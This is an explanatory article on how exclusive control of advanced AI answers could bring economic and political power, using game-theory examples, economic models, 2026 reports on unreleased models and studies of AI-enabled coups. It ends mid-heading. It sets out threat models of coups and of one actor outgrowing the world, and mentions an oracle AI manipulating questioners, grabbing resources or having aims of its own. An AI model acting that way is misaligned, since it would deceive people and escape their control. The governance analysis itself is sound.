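# Control over access to advanced AI-generated insight as a source of power, and the historical comparisons used to judge it

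## What it means to control access to AI-generated insight

AI-generated insight is output from an artificial intelligence (AI) system that people could not have produced as well or as soon, such as a scientific result, a design, a forecast or strategic advice. Control over access to it means the ability to decide who may put questions to the system and who receives the answers. Researchers who study AI governance treat that ability as a possible source of great economic and political power. Part of the case rests on historical comparisons with conquests, trading companies, export bans, the early years of nuclear weapons, and large patent holdings.

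Mathematics offered a mild example in September 2026, when OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, claimed that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. It did not name the problems or say when it would publish, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If the claim was right, one company spent some weeks holding answers that specialists had sought for decades. The public could not ask the model follow-up questions. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. It had posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model, and the average result had taken about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI gave no date for releasing the model, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

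It is still unclear how far ahead of the field the model was. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error in a proof, and Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have a computer-checkable version. But OpenAI clearly controlled access to the results, since it chose the questions, saw the answers first and decided when everyone else would see them. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an advisory panel of mathematicians had urged AI companies to publish such results promptly, but the panel had no power to require it. The owner of such a model might have the same control over answers about battery chemistry or the weak points of a rival's computer networks that are years ahead of anyone else's, and might publish nothing.

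### Owners, users and gatekeepers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developer normally uses it inside the company before giving outsiders access, and sometimes without ever doing so. This is called internal deployment. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes ten results, on problems from sphere packing to quantum complexity, that came from an internal version of its Astra model before the model's release. The company estimated that the computing for all ten solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 at the prices it charged for its Sol model, excluding the cost of building the model. A university department could have paid that much, but it could not have bought the answers because OpenAI was not yet selling access.

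Astra came out in September, and Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) noted that Anthropic and Google had reported their own mathematical advances. Exclusive access, where one person or a small group can use capabilities that others cannot, was brief in this case and perhaps incomplete. Besides keeping a model secret or selling it to the public, developers can choose a restricted release, which offers the model or its full capabilities only to chosen users, as several did with their strongest models in 2026. They can also publish an open-weight model, whose numerical parameters anyone can download and run.

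One party can own an AI model, another can use it, and a third can decide who else may use it. A subscriber uses a model without owning it. A company that publishes its model's weights may keep the copyright, but it gives up most of its practical control over who runs the model. A government can order a model's owner to serve some customers and refuse others without taking ownership itself. Running a large open-weight model still requires expensive hardware, so the companies that supply the hardware can limit access. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 83% by value in the first quarter of 2026, and the combined share of the world's AI computing capacity held by Amazon, Microsoft and Google at over two-thirds.

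The owner of an AI model who publishes one of its answers can't take that answer back, but still controls who can use the model to ask more questions. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture about a geometry problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Other mathematicians could read the argument and build on it, and OpenAI later listed five papers that did. The model was still unreleased at the time of the announcement.

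### Three ways to draw power from answers

Someone who controls such a model can act on its answers, supply them to others on chosen terms, or withhold them. They can act on an answer by, for example, building a battery or placing a trade before anyone else knows it would work. They can also sell or lend access on conditions such as a price or a promise not to compete. Withholding an answer can give them leverage even if they have no direct use for it, provided somebody else needs it.

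Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, describe a small game that brings out the arithmetic, though they built it for another purpose: to find out whether an AI can help well-meaning users without also helping attackers. A treasure lies in one of two places, with equal probability, and two players each choose one place to search. A player who finds it alone gets 1 and the other gets 0. In every other case they get ½ each. With no advice, each player can expect ½. Now an adviser tells one of them where the treasure is. She goes there. Half the time her opponent happens to guess right and they split it, and half the time he guesses wrong and she takes it all, so she can expect

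½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾

and he is left with ¼. If the adviser tells both of them, both go to the right place and each is back at ½.

In this game, the answer is valuable only because the other player doesn't have it. Mattsson and colleagues do not let the adviser charge a fee, but their calculation can be extended to include one. The first player would pay up to ¼ to be the only one who knows. Her opponent, once he learns of the sale, would pay up to ¼ to know as well, so the adviser can collect from either player without looking for treasure.

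Most research remains valuable when it is shared. A cure for a disease, for example, keeps nearly all its medical value when every hospital has it. Mattsson and colleagues chose zero-sum games, in which one side gains exactly what the other loses, because help and harm have precise definitions there. They say they do not think most real interactions are zero-sum. Exclusive access matters most when people compete over something fixed, as in a patent race or a war.

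Open publication does not guarantee even-handedness either. In another of their games, there are four equally likely situations, and knowing which one holds lets the first player win in two of them and the second player win in the other two. If an adviser always announces the truth, each player has a ½ chance of winning. If the adviser announces only the two situations that favour the first player, and does not reveal which of the other two holds, her chance rises to ¾, even though both players hear every announcement. An owner who chooses which questions to ask and which answers to publish could similarly favour one side while treating all readers alike.

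Privileged access can also backfire. Mattsson and colleagues construct a non-zero-sum game in which a player with a private, loyal and well-informed adviser gets a payoff of 2, instead of the 3 she would get without the adviser. Her opponent knows about the adviser, expects her to play differently, and switches to a move that leaves her worse off. The effect of an advantage therefore depends partly on whether rivals know of it and have time to respond, even when a historical example makes it look automatic.

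### From the oracle to the people who question it

A question-answering AI is usually called an oracle, a name that came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, according to *Oracle AI*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the early debate took place. *Superintelligence 15* (Grace, 2014), part of a reading guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defines an oracle as an AI that only answers questions.

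People were discussing who should be allowed to question an oracle well before the book. On a mailing list in 2005, Michael Wilson called it hopelessly naive to make an oracle generally available, and thought that careful researchers might do better to use one in secret. Bostrom (2005), in *Re: Passive AI*, replied, "Those who could ask the Oracle questions would be in a very powerful position." He thought access plainly had to be limited in some way, since a terrorist might ask for the best way to destroy the world. On who should set the limits, he said only that there were different options and that it might be difficult to ensure that the best one prevailed.

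Later writers mostly did not develop his point. They concentrated on whether the machine itself would be safe, for instance whether it might manipulate the people who questioned it or grab resources to answer more accurately. Grace's summary of the 2014 chapter has one line on the danger that people might misuse an oracle that works as intended.

By 2025, companies were already deploying some models without releasing them to the public, as Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought observes in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers-advice group 80,000 Hours. She writes that access to the very best capabilities could become very limited if those capabilities grow more dangerous or the market grows less competitive. A 2025 report on AI-enabled coups also treated exclusive access as a danger in its own right.

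The older concern about safety remains, and it now conflicts with the newer concern about who controls access. Mattsson and colleagues suggest careful screening of users as one way to help defenders without helping attackers, and they note that developers already limit early access to some frontier models to approved parties. But a developer who screens users for good reasons still decides who may ask questions. Mattsson and colleagues also recognise that access to an oracle is a potentially powerful resource, and that someone has to select its users because any real system has limited capacity.

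### Market power and the extreme case

Stead and Hobbs offer a way to distinguish the familiar power of a company that charges a high price for the best model from something much worse. Following the sociologist Max Weber, they say an actor has power if it can secure the outcomes it favours even when others resist. They define extreme AI-driven power concentration as a scenario in which AI lets one actor or a small group gain enough power to severely disempower most people. That power may be economic, political, military, or over what people know and believe. The disempowerment must also become structurally entrenched, "creating a self-reinforcing order that cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed".

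The definition has three parts: acquiring power, disempowering the majority, and entrenchment. Under acquisition, Stead and Hobbs list what they call asymmetric software access, where only one or a few actors can use the most advanced systems. This can develop gradually, rapidly through an intelligence explosion (a self-reinforcing acceleration of AI progress once AI does most AI research), or suddenly if somebody hacks the systems or takes control of them by force. They also list control of chips and data centres, and the combination of AI with a strength that an actor already has. Wide access may not be a complete solution, since in one of their examples a developer makes its systems available to everybody and still captures almost all of the economic benefit.

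Disempowerment means people lose something they had, such as a political voice, an income from their work, or the ability to find out what is going on. Entrenchment means the usual ways of getting it back no longer work. Stead and Hobbs mention a self-reinforcing capability lead that no rival ever closes, and a society that has come to depend on AI systems for its basic functions.

OpenAI's few weeks of exclusive access to its mathematical results took it, at most, a short way into the first part. Nobody lost a vote or a livelihood, and competitors were working on similar systems. The world is still far from the extreme case. 80,000 Hours points out that no country earns more than about a quarter of world output and no company as much as 1%. Even seizing the most powerful government would fall short, since no single institution today makes all the important decisions, but it could be a large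 step towards the extreme case. Power could also become that concentrated without a seizure. In one version from the 80,000 Hours interview with Hadshar, a small group of oligarchs ends up making the decisions that matter while most people go along happily because they are getting rich.

Stead and Hobbs put no number on "severely" or "meaningfully", so people who agree on the definition can still disagree about whether a given monopoly meets it. Such a monopoly may also never arise. Hadshar concedes that the gains from using AI to improve AI may be weak, in which case no developer could keep a large lead, and that people who hold power now will fight hard to keep it.

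### What a historical comparison can prove

The extreme case has not happened yet, so the evidence about it is indirect. Stead and Hobbs propose historical case studies as one way to judge how likely and how severe the risks are. If a small group once used superior knowledge to rule a large population, that proves it is possible. Such a case can also show what else had to be in place, especially when compared with a similar case that turned out differently. It cannot show how often such things happen, and most of the problems with using historical cases come from this limit.

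People choose historical examples because they are memorable, and successful bids for dominance are far more memorable than failed ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten powers in history achieved lasting dominance and that nine of them held some exclusive knowledge. The probability that a dominant power had such a lead is then 90%. Anyone worried about AI needs the reverse, the probability that a power with such a lead becomes dominant. Calculating it requires counting everybody who ever held a comparable lead, including the states, firms and guilds that got little from it. If there were 300 of them, the probability would be 9 in 300, or 3%. The real probability is difficult to estimate because nobody has a full list of those who held such leads.

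80,000 Hours refers to several historical coups in which a few battalions took power by persuading other forces not to intervene. These examples show that a small force can be enough, but not how often coups happen. 80,000 Hours also remarks that there are almost never coups in mature democracies, which is evidence of how often they happen.

The bias may run in both directions, since the record could also omit advantages that their holders kept secret and quietly benefited from. Even a perfect count of past cases would not settle whether AI breaks the pattern. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, each of whom could in principle leak, quit or object. Hadshar worries that a group with a large enough AI workforce would need far fewer people, and so would have far fewer to persuade.

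Cases as different as a sixteenth-century conquest and a twentieth-century patent portfolio are hard to compare at all without a common set of questions. Five will do:

1. What was scarce? It may have been the knowledge itself, or the equipment, the skilled people or the legal permission to use it. With the ten Astra results it was access to the model, since the computing was cheap.
2. How long did the lead last? A lead is the time a follower needs to reach what the leader can do now. A few months may be plenty if the leader can do something irreversible in them, and ten years may be worth little if the leader cannot.
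3. How did the holder convert the lead into power? Acting on knowledge, supplying it and withholding it leave different people dependent on the holder, and to different degrees.
4. What else did that conversion need? Allies, money, an army or a friendly court may have done much of the work that a retelling credits to superior knowledge. Selection bias hides these conditions especially well, because the people who had the knowledge and lacked the rest are the ones whom nobody remembers.
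5. What ended it? Often the answer is diffusion, the spread of a technique beyond those who first had it, through copying, theft, emigration or independent discovery. In other cases a government or court forced the holder to share, or the holder gave the advantage up.

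## How exclusive access to answers could produce wealth

### Why knowledge is hard to sell

The adviser in the treasure game could charge up to ¼ for the location, but she might have trouble collecting. If she names the place first, the player can dig without paying, but if she won't name it, the player has only her word that she knows. The economist Kenneth Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, called this a fundamental paradox, because a buyer can't tell what information is worth until he has it, and by then he has no need to pay.

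Arrow also argued that a sale can destroy the seller's monopoly, because copying information costs almost nothing and any buyer can pass it on. Patents help only partly, because using an idea tends to reveal it and employees carry ideas with them when they change jobs. Without legal protection, the owner can keep a secure monopoly only by using the information themselves. Arrow doubted that this would be very profitable either, since other people may be better placed to exploit it. For example, a chemist who discovers a better battery material probably doesn't own a battery factory.

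AI developers avoid part of the problem by selling access to a model instead of selling individual answers. The customer pays before seeing the answer and guesses its value from the model's record, much as Arrow expected buyers to rely on the average value of similar information in the past. The customer receives the answer but not the model. But the price then has little to do with what the answer is worth. Developers usually charge by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word, so a customer pays roughly the same for a routine memo as for an equally long description of a valuable drug.

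To earn what the drug is worth, the developer itself would have to ask the question. Arrow's paper suggests why a large developer might do this well. Research is risky, and nobody will insure a company against failing to discover something, but a corporation that runs many small projects can use the profits from its successes to cover the losses from its failures. OpenAI's 4,000 mathematical problems were such a portfolio, although the company gave the results away.

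### Private gain and public benefit

Arrow worried that inventors earn too little, so society gets too little research. In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, Hirshleifer (1971) found that there can also be an incentive to do too much research, because private knowledge can earn its holder far more than it adds to society.

His example is an economy that contains only corn. Everyone has 100 units today. Next year has a 60% chance of being good, in which case everyone will have 200 units. If it is bad, everyone will have 80. People can trade claims to next year's corn. A claim to one unit in a good year costs 0.3 units of today's corn, and a claim to one unit in a bad year costs 0.5.

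Now one woman learns that the year will be good. She knows that her 80 bad-year claims are worthless, but nobody else does, so she sells them for 80 × 0.5 = 40 units. She uses those to buy 40 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 133 more good-year claims, and ends up with 333 units instead of 200. The total amount of corn has not changed, so her gain is other people's loss. If everybody had heard the news at the same time, prices would have adjusted and each person would have kept 200 units. So the community as a whole should pay nothing for the forecast, even though any one member would pay a lot to be the only person who had it.

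She can do even better by speculating. She spends her entire wealth of 200 units on good-year claims at 0.3 each, then announces what she knows. The announcement raises the price to 0.5 and her wealth to 333 units, before she has consumed anything. She therefore wants to keep the information secret until she has finished buying, and then make it public.

A public forecast does become useful once people can produce things as well as trade them, because they can prepare for the right kind of year. A private forecast may not lead to that preparation. In Hirshleifer's example, each person has a small investment that can yield either 25 units in a good year or 24 in a bad one. Someone who privately knows that the year will be good still invests for a bad one, because at the going prices she can sell the bad-year yield for 24 × 0.5 = 12 and the good-year yield for only 25 × 0.3 = 7.5.

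Forecasts are a special case because everyone eventually finds out next year's weather, while a new alloy may stay hidden until somebody looks for it. But Hirshleifer thought much the same reasoning applied to discoveries. His example was Eli Whitney, who patented the cotton gin in 1794 and spent years trying to enforce the patent, largely without success. Whitney could instead have bet on the prices his machine was likely to move, such as those of cotton, land that could grow it, and enslaved people. But he had limited money to bet, and many other events might have moved the price of cotton. A large AI company would have much more money, and perhaps a model that could estimate some of the other risks, so both limits would probably constrain it less.

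Hirshleifer allowed that such profits could be larger or smaller than the social value of an invention, because the size of a price movement has no fixed relation to how useful the invention is.

### Sell, build or keep

A developer with the best model has three broad ways to make money from it. It can sell access to the model, sell products built with the model, or keep the model to itself and use it to trade or make discoveries.

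If a developer sells access to its model, the price it can charge depends on the gap between that model and the next best one. Suppose an answer from the frontier model is worth $10 to a customer, and a nearly free open-weight model gives an answer worth $9. The developer can charge about $1. If both answers become more valuable by the same amount, the developer can still charge only about $1, and the customer gets the benefit of the improvement.

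An AI developer that builds products can charge for the finished work, such as a piece of software, instead of the tokens used to make it. But it then has to compete with its own customers, many of whom know their trades better than it does.

Keeping the model private makes most sense when a second user would reduce the owner's profit. A trader who notices an asset selling at different prices on two exchanges can profit from the difference, but every additional trader narrows it. Someone who sold that observation widely would probably earn less than someone who traded on it quietly. The market for a disease cure, however, may be so large that its owner does best by licensing it to companies with factories and sales staff.

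Developers have to choose among the three when computing power is scarce, because a chip can't be used to answer customers' questions and do research at the same time. In a hypothetical case, a developer can earn $10,000 by selling a thousand hours of computing to customers. If it spends the same hours looking for a battery material, it has a 1% chance of finding one. The discovery would be worth $5 million to a company with a clear lead, but only $200,000 if a rival made it in the same month. The search is therefore worth $50,000 on average to a developer that is well ahead and $2,000 to one with close rivals, so only the developer that is well ahead should expect to earn more by searching than by selling.

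The value of exclusive access also depends on how long it takes to turn an answer into money. A trade may pay off within days, but a battery factory may take years to build, so a lead of a few months is worth little there unless a patent extends the advantage.

Selling access can also shorten a developer's lead, because customers can use a model's output to train a competing model. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives this as one reason why technology is so hard to contain. It also cites OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, whose announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. A developer that keeps its model to itself slows the copying but gives up income that would help pay for the next model. It may compromise by selling its second-best model or by restricting the release of its best one.

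### Whether the best models are too valuable to sell

In mid-2026, Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argued that leading developers might stop making their best models generally available. If one or two developers were far ahead, it argued, each would do best to sell access at a high markup. If several were level, access would become cheap and the profits would go to whoever had the best products and the most computing power. The article placed OpenAI and Anthropic between these cases, with a narrow lead. Developers in that position might use their best models to build products that competitors with older models could not match, particularly if they expected to end up competing on products anyway.

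Big Technology wrote that five to seven developers might soon be at the frontier and conceded that the scenario might be unlikely. Withdrawing the best models would probably wreck the developers' income from selling access just as they prepared to go public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, rejected the idea that same week, saying, "Concentration of power with AI is a terrifying thing." His statement is some evidence of OpenAI's intentions, but it does not bind the company if the finances change.

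In *Three theses on AI value capture*, the economist Luis Garicano and his co-author Saa-Requejo argue that owners of the best models will capture little of their value, because their customers can leave at once and their suppliers are close to monopolists. A company can change AI provider by editing a configuration file, whereas someone who leaves Facebook loses contact with friends. Open-weight models also limit what anyone can charge. The most used Chinese model, MiniMax M2.5, cost $1.15 per million output tokens, compared with $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

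Developers can still have very large sales. Anthropic told investors in 2026 that it expected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion and its first operating profit, about $559 million, a margin of around 5%. Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect developers to spend whatever they earn on the next model, because any developer that stops to collect profits gets overtaken. They compare this with EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. EMI spent its scanner revenue on staying ahead, and by 1980 it needed rescuing.

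Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect suppliers to do much better than AI developers. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC makes most of the relevant chips on a production process called N3. AI chips took 9% of its N3 output in 2025, and they cite a forecast of 60% in 2026 and 90% in 2027. TSMC, the makers of memory chips, and Nvidia can collect much of the profit that people expect the developers to make. They also cite survey experiments that asked people how much money they would need to give up AI chatbots. The estimated benefit to users was substantially larger than the companies' revenue.

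The two arguments are more compatible than they seem. If competition makes access cheap, as Garicano and Saa-Requejo say, then selling access is a poor business and a developer has more reason to try something else. The arguments differ on whether that alternative would succeed. Garicano and Saa-Requejo think intelligence is rarely what holds an organisation back. A tax authority can already use AI to find suspicious returns, but it must justify every adverse decision legally and defend it on appeal. A slightly more capable model would help little with those obligations, and OpenAI has no particular expertise in running a tax office.

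Their argument is strong for tax offices and weaker for financial trading or software, where a better answer can be worth a lot by itself. They allow that coding might be an exception if heavy use of a model supplies the experience that improves it, and they describe an AI that improves itself as the extreme case. So a developer that keeps its best model to itself would probably make money first in a few fields where success depends mostly on being right early.

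### How far ahead the leaders are

Both arguments depend on the size of the lead, which is hard to measure. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the best closed model scored 3.3% higher than the best open-weight model in March 2026, up from 0.5% in August 2024. The scores are chess-style ratings from a public leaderboard where people compare two answers and vote for the one they prefer. Anthropic had 1,503 points and the Chinese developer DeepSeek had 1,424. Under the standard chess formula, voters would prefer Anthropic's answer to DeepSeek's about 61% of the time.

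The top four companies were nearly tied, within 25 points of each other. But similar results on everyday questions may hide large differences on difficult ones, since two models can write equally good letters even if only one can design a chip. A commenter on Garicano and Saa-Requejo's essay, who had co-written a proposal for a European public AI laboratory, said that Chinese open-weight models seemed to be falling further behind once independent testers examined them. The commenter cited an American government evaluation of a DeepSeek model from May 2026.

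A percentage on a leaderboard also doesn't say how many months a follower needs to catch up, and the months matter a great deal. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an economy with 25% of world output has exclusive access to AI that makes it grow by 30% a year, while everyone else grows by 3%. At the start, the ratio of its output to everyone else's is 1:3. Each year the ratio rises by a factor of 1.30 ÷ 1.03 ≈ 1.26, so after *t* years it is

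(1/3) × 1.26^*t*

To have 90% of world output, the leader must produce nine times as much as everyone else combined, a ratio 27 times the one it started with. That takes about 14 years. If the others get the same AI sooner and also start growing at 30%, the leader's share stays at the level it has reached.

| How long the lead lasts | Leader's share of world output at the end |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 26.5% |
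| 1 year | 29.6% |
| 5 years | 51.6% |
| 10 years | 77.4% |
| 14 years | 89.7% |

A four-month lead makes the leader about 8% richer than it would otherwise have been. For a large economy that is a lot of money, but far too little to make it dominant.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In that example the leader's growth rate never changes. Forethought considers whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, through accelerating economic growth alone, without attacking anyone. It describes its post as speculative and notes that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth very much.

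It starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI and robots that can do essentially all human work. A country could then turn its output into more workers, who would produce more output, and so on. In Forethought's simple model the growth rate rises with the size of the economy. If output starts at Y₀, then after *t* years it is

Y₀ ÷ (1 − *k*Y₀*t*)

where *k* is a constant. To see what this does, give one economy an output of 2 and another an output of 1, and set *k* at 0.01. They start by growing at 2% and 1% a year. After 40 years the larger economy is six times the size of the smaller one, and after 49 years it is 51 times the size, although neither ever had better technology than the other.

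Trade weakens the argument. If the United States has 25% of world output and everyone else trades with each other, the other 75% is the larger economy and pulls ahead. So Forethought concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output to begin with. It thinks the United States could get there. Britain's share of the world economy grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought says a similar rise would take America to about 70%. (Eight times 25% is of course more than the whole world, but multiplying the ratio of 1:3 by eight gives 8:3, or about 73%.)

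No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be expensive. For example, America would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about making chip equipment. Forethought thinks a country might accept a temporary loss if it expected to double its output every year afterwards.

Diffusion, the spread of technology to other countries, is the most serious objection Forethought raises to the idea that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did when they grew quickly during the twentieth century. Other countries can take apart a chip or a robot that they buy. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by helping, say, German factories build better machines, and those machines would then be in Germany. The government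 could forbid such sales, but that would make the country poorer in the short run and might lose the business to China. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to stop diffusion. It thinks this would most likely happen through an allied bloc that excludes authoritarian rivals.

A country or company could make a short lead permanent by seizing resources that nobody owns yet. Forethought gives the example of solar energy in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. But if rivals anticipated this and claimed shares in proportion to their economies, the leader would only preserve its existing advantage.

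Forethought also asks whether a single company could do it, and thinks this unlikely but surprisingly plausible. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, perhaps by buying most of the world's AI chips. It would then need more physical capital, such as factories and machines, than the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion. Suppose the company acquires $1 trillion and has nine months before a rival catches up. If its capital doubles every month, it ends with 2⁹ = $512 trillion, which is enough. But Forethought estimated that capital would double about once a year after AGI. At that rate the company would need almost nine years, and it would also need governments not to intervene. In a later note in the post, Forethought says faster doubling now seems more plausible, because a company might first use AI to make its AI much better.

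### Whether AI research could lengthen the lead

A company that leads in AI might widen its lead if its AI helps build the next one. Anthropic published figures on this in September 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* puts the earlier figure at 1% in March. Claude "leads" a task when it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. This is the second-highest level on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI. Anthropic said none of the work it measured had reached the highest level, at which the AI needs no human involvement. In August, about 30,000 AI agents (copies of the model that carry out tasks on their own) were working on Anthropic's main internal platform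 at any one time.

Anthropic calculated the index from its own records, including Slack messages, so outsiders can't easily check it. The index also measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people reviewing code had become the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of it. This is an old problem in computing, known as Amdahl's law. If AI does half of a job ten times faster and the other half takes as long as before, the whole job takes 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55 of the original time, which makes it only about 1.8 times faster.

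Cunningham and colleagues try to work out when AI progress would keep accelerating even if nobody added researchers or chips. They multiply three quantities:

1. How much algorithms improve when research effort grows. They estimate this at about 1, since both have been roughly tripling each year.
2. How much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable.
3. How much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve. They put this at about 6.5, measuring capability with an index from Epoch AI that combines many tests.

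Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is greater than 1, so the second number must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on Epoch's index must make AI research at least 15% more productive.

The available evidence suggests that each additional point in a model's score raises engineers' productivity by about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, which works out to about 9% per point. To reach the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, they would have had to become roughly ten times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, but they also think the gain per point is rising, so they do not rule out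 such an acceleration in the near future.

It might also stop soon after it started. Suppose training a model involves two necessary steps that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step came to need no computing at all, the whole process would be only twice as efficient. Experiments also need chips as well as ideas, and good training data may run short. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising code, from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. AI could speed up mathematics and software dramatically while messier work hardly changed. A company might then be decades ahead in some branch of mathematics without being much richer.

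Better secrecy is another way to lengthen the lead. A reader replying to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on LessWrong argued that leaks and spying would decline sharply once AIs did the research, because no human would know the important secrets. The reader also thought that even a small nation with a head start of years, or possibly months, could outgrow the world if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo. The argument about secrecy partly answers Forethought's objection about diffusion, but rivals could still take apart any robot the leader sold them.

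Faster progress would make each month of a lead worth more. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI researchers could produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. At ten times the present pace, a four-month lead would contain as much progress as 40 months do now. But they expect less acceleration where research depends on slow or expensive experiments, as drug development does. A company with a four-month lead might therefore finish a lot of software before its rivals caught up, but not yet have results from its first drug trial.

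## How exclusive access to advice could produce political power

### Who decides when only the adviser knows

A finance minister may have sole authority to sign decisions about her country's banks. If she understands few of those decisions and her adviser understands nearly all of them, his preferences will determine most of the outcomes.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a superior and a subordinate face several projects that look identical until somebody investigates. Some are bad enough that choosing blindly would be worse than doing nothing. The superior learns everything about the projects with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*; otherwise, each learns nothing. If the superior is informed, she picks her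 own favourite. If only the subordinate is informed, he recommends his favourite and she approves it. If neither is informed, they do no project.

Suppose an official knows the answer 20% of the time and her AI adviser knows it 90% of the time. She decides 20% of cases herself. The adviser effectively decides

(1 − 0.2) × 0.9 = 72%

and in the remaining 8% nobody knows enough to act.

The official has good reason to follow the adviser when she is ignorant, even if he usually prefers a different project. Suppose her favourite project is worth 100 to her, there is a 70% chance that his favourite is the same one, and his choice is worth nothing to her if it isn't. She gets 20 on average if she ignores his advice, and 20 + 72 × 0.7 = 70.4 if she follows it when she is ignorant. If their favourites coincide only 10% of the time, following him still gives her 27.2 on average.

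That result depends on his advice never being worse than useless. An official who thought it might be harmful would be more careful, and Aghion and Tirole expect superiors to defer only when the two sides' aims are not too opposed. Real officials also know a little about most things, whereas officials in the model have either complete knowledge or none. Real officials can also ask for evidence, and if the adviser can prove what he claims, even an ignorant superior can refuse to approve anything until the evidence rules out the harmful options.

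The 72% was calculated with the official's knowledge held fixed, but a good adviser gives her less reason to study. In the model, her benefit from learning more is proportional to 1 − *αe*, where *α* is the chance that she and the adviser prefer the same option. With *α* at 0.7, improving the adviser from *e* = 0.5 to 0.9 cuts 1 − *αe* from 0.65 to 0.37. She would then study less, and he would decide even more. Overwork and urgency have a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole mention outside examiners who wait for a finished thesis before getting involved, and then usually have to accept it.

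When the adviser is an AI system, the real authority belongs to whoever can shape its answers, which may be its developer or a person who controls its instructions. (It could also belong to the system itself, if it had aims of its own.)

A second adviser would change this a good deal. Suppose it also knows the answer 90% of the time, independently of the first. Each adviser then decides alone in only 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 7.2% of cases. In another 64.8% both know, and the official can compare their proposals. If she can check their evidence, she gets her favourite whenever either adviser proposes it, which happens 1 − 0.3² = 91% of the time instead of 70%. If she can't, she at least knows to look harder when they disagree.

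The second adviser has to be good, though. If it had the answer only half the time, the first would still decide 36% of cases alone. It also has to be independent. 80,000 Hours describes a fictional future in which a president wants to block a merger between two AI companies. Economic models running on one company's technology predict collapse if he does, and the proposal to block it is quietly dropped. Citizens ask their own AI advisers about the merger, but most of those are weaker versions of the same two companies' models, and they defend it.

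### How access could narrow

An adviser can influence an official while leaving her in her job, but someone with a private adviser could also use it to take power from other people. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this risk in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as strategy, persuasion and weapons development, and they say the systems of 2025 were far from that. They argue that if everybody had such AI, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because rival groups could keep each other in check. The risk of a takeover therefore depends heavily on whether access stays broad.

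They expect the number of leading AI projects to shrink for three reasons. Training the best models is getting more expensive, so fewer organisations can afford it. The first project to automate AI research might pull far ahead of the rest. And a government worried about terrorists or foreign rivals might merge the projects into one, as a commission of the US Congress had already proposed. The leading project could then extend its advantage by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or sabotaging them.

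So far the evidence for this is mixed. The top four companies were nearly level on a public leaderboard in March 2026, which one wouldn't expect if the number of leading competitors were shrinking. But the leaderboard ranks models that people can try, and developers already use new models internally for months before release. If progress sped up, those months would matter more.

Access may also narrow within a project. When Forethought published the report, many employees of AI companies could use versions of their models with few safety restrictions, and the public got more restricted versions later. As the models become more dangerous, companies will have good reasons to limit what employees can do with them. But a chief executive could ask for an exemption, perhaps because monitoring slows him down, and a head of state could cite national security. Employees might struggle to refuse either.

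Employees may also lose access because the company no longer needs them. Researchers use the strongest models today because they build the next ones. If AI did that work, only a few executives might still have access. Fewer people would then know what the models could do, and Forethought noted that no rule required companies to publish the capabilities of models they used internally. Companies have not reached that stage, and people were still supervising the work that Anthropic measured in 2026.

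### What an incumbent could do with better advice

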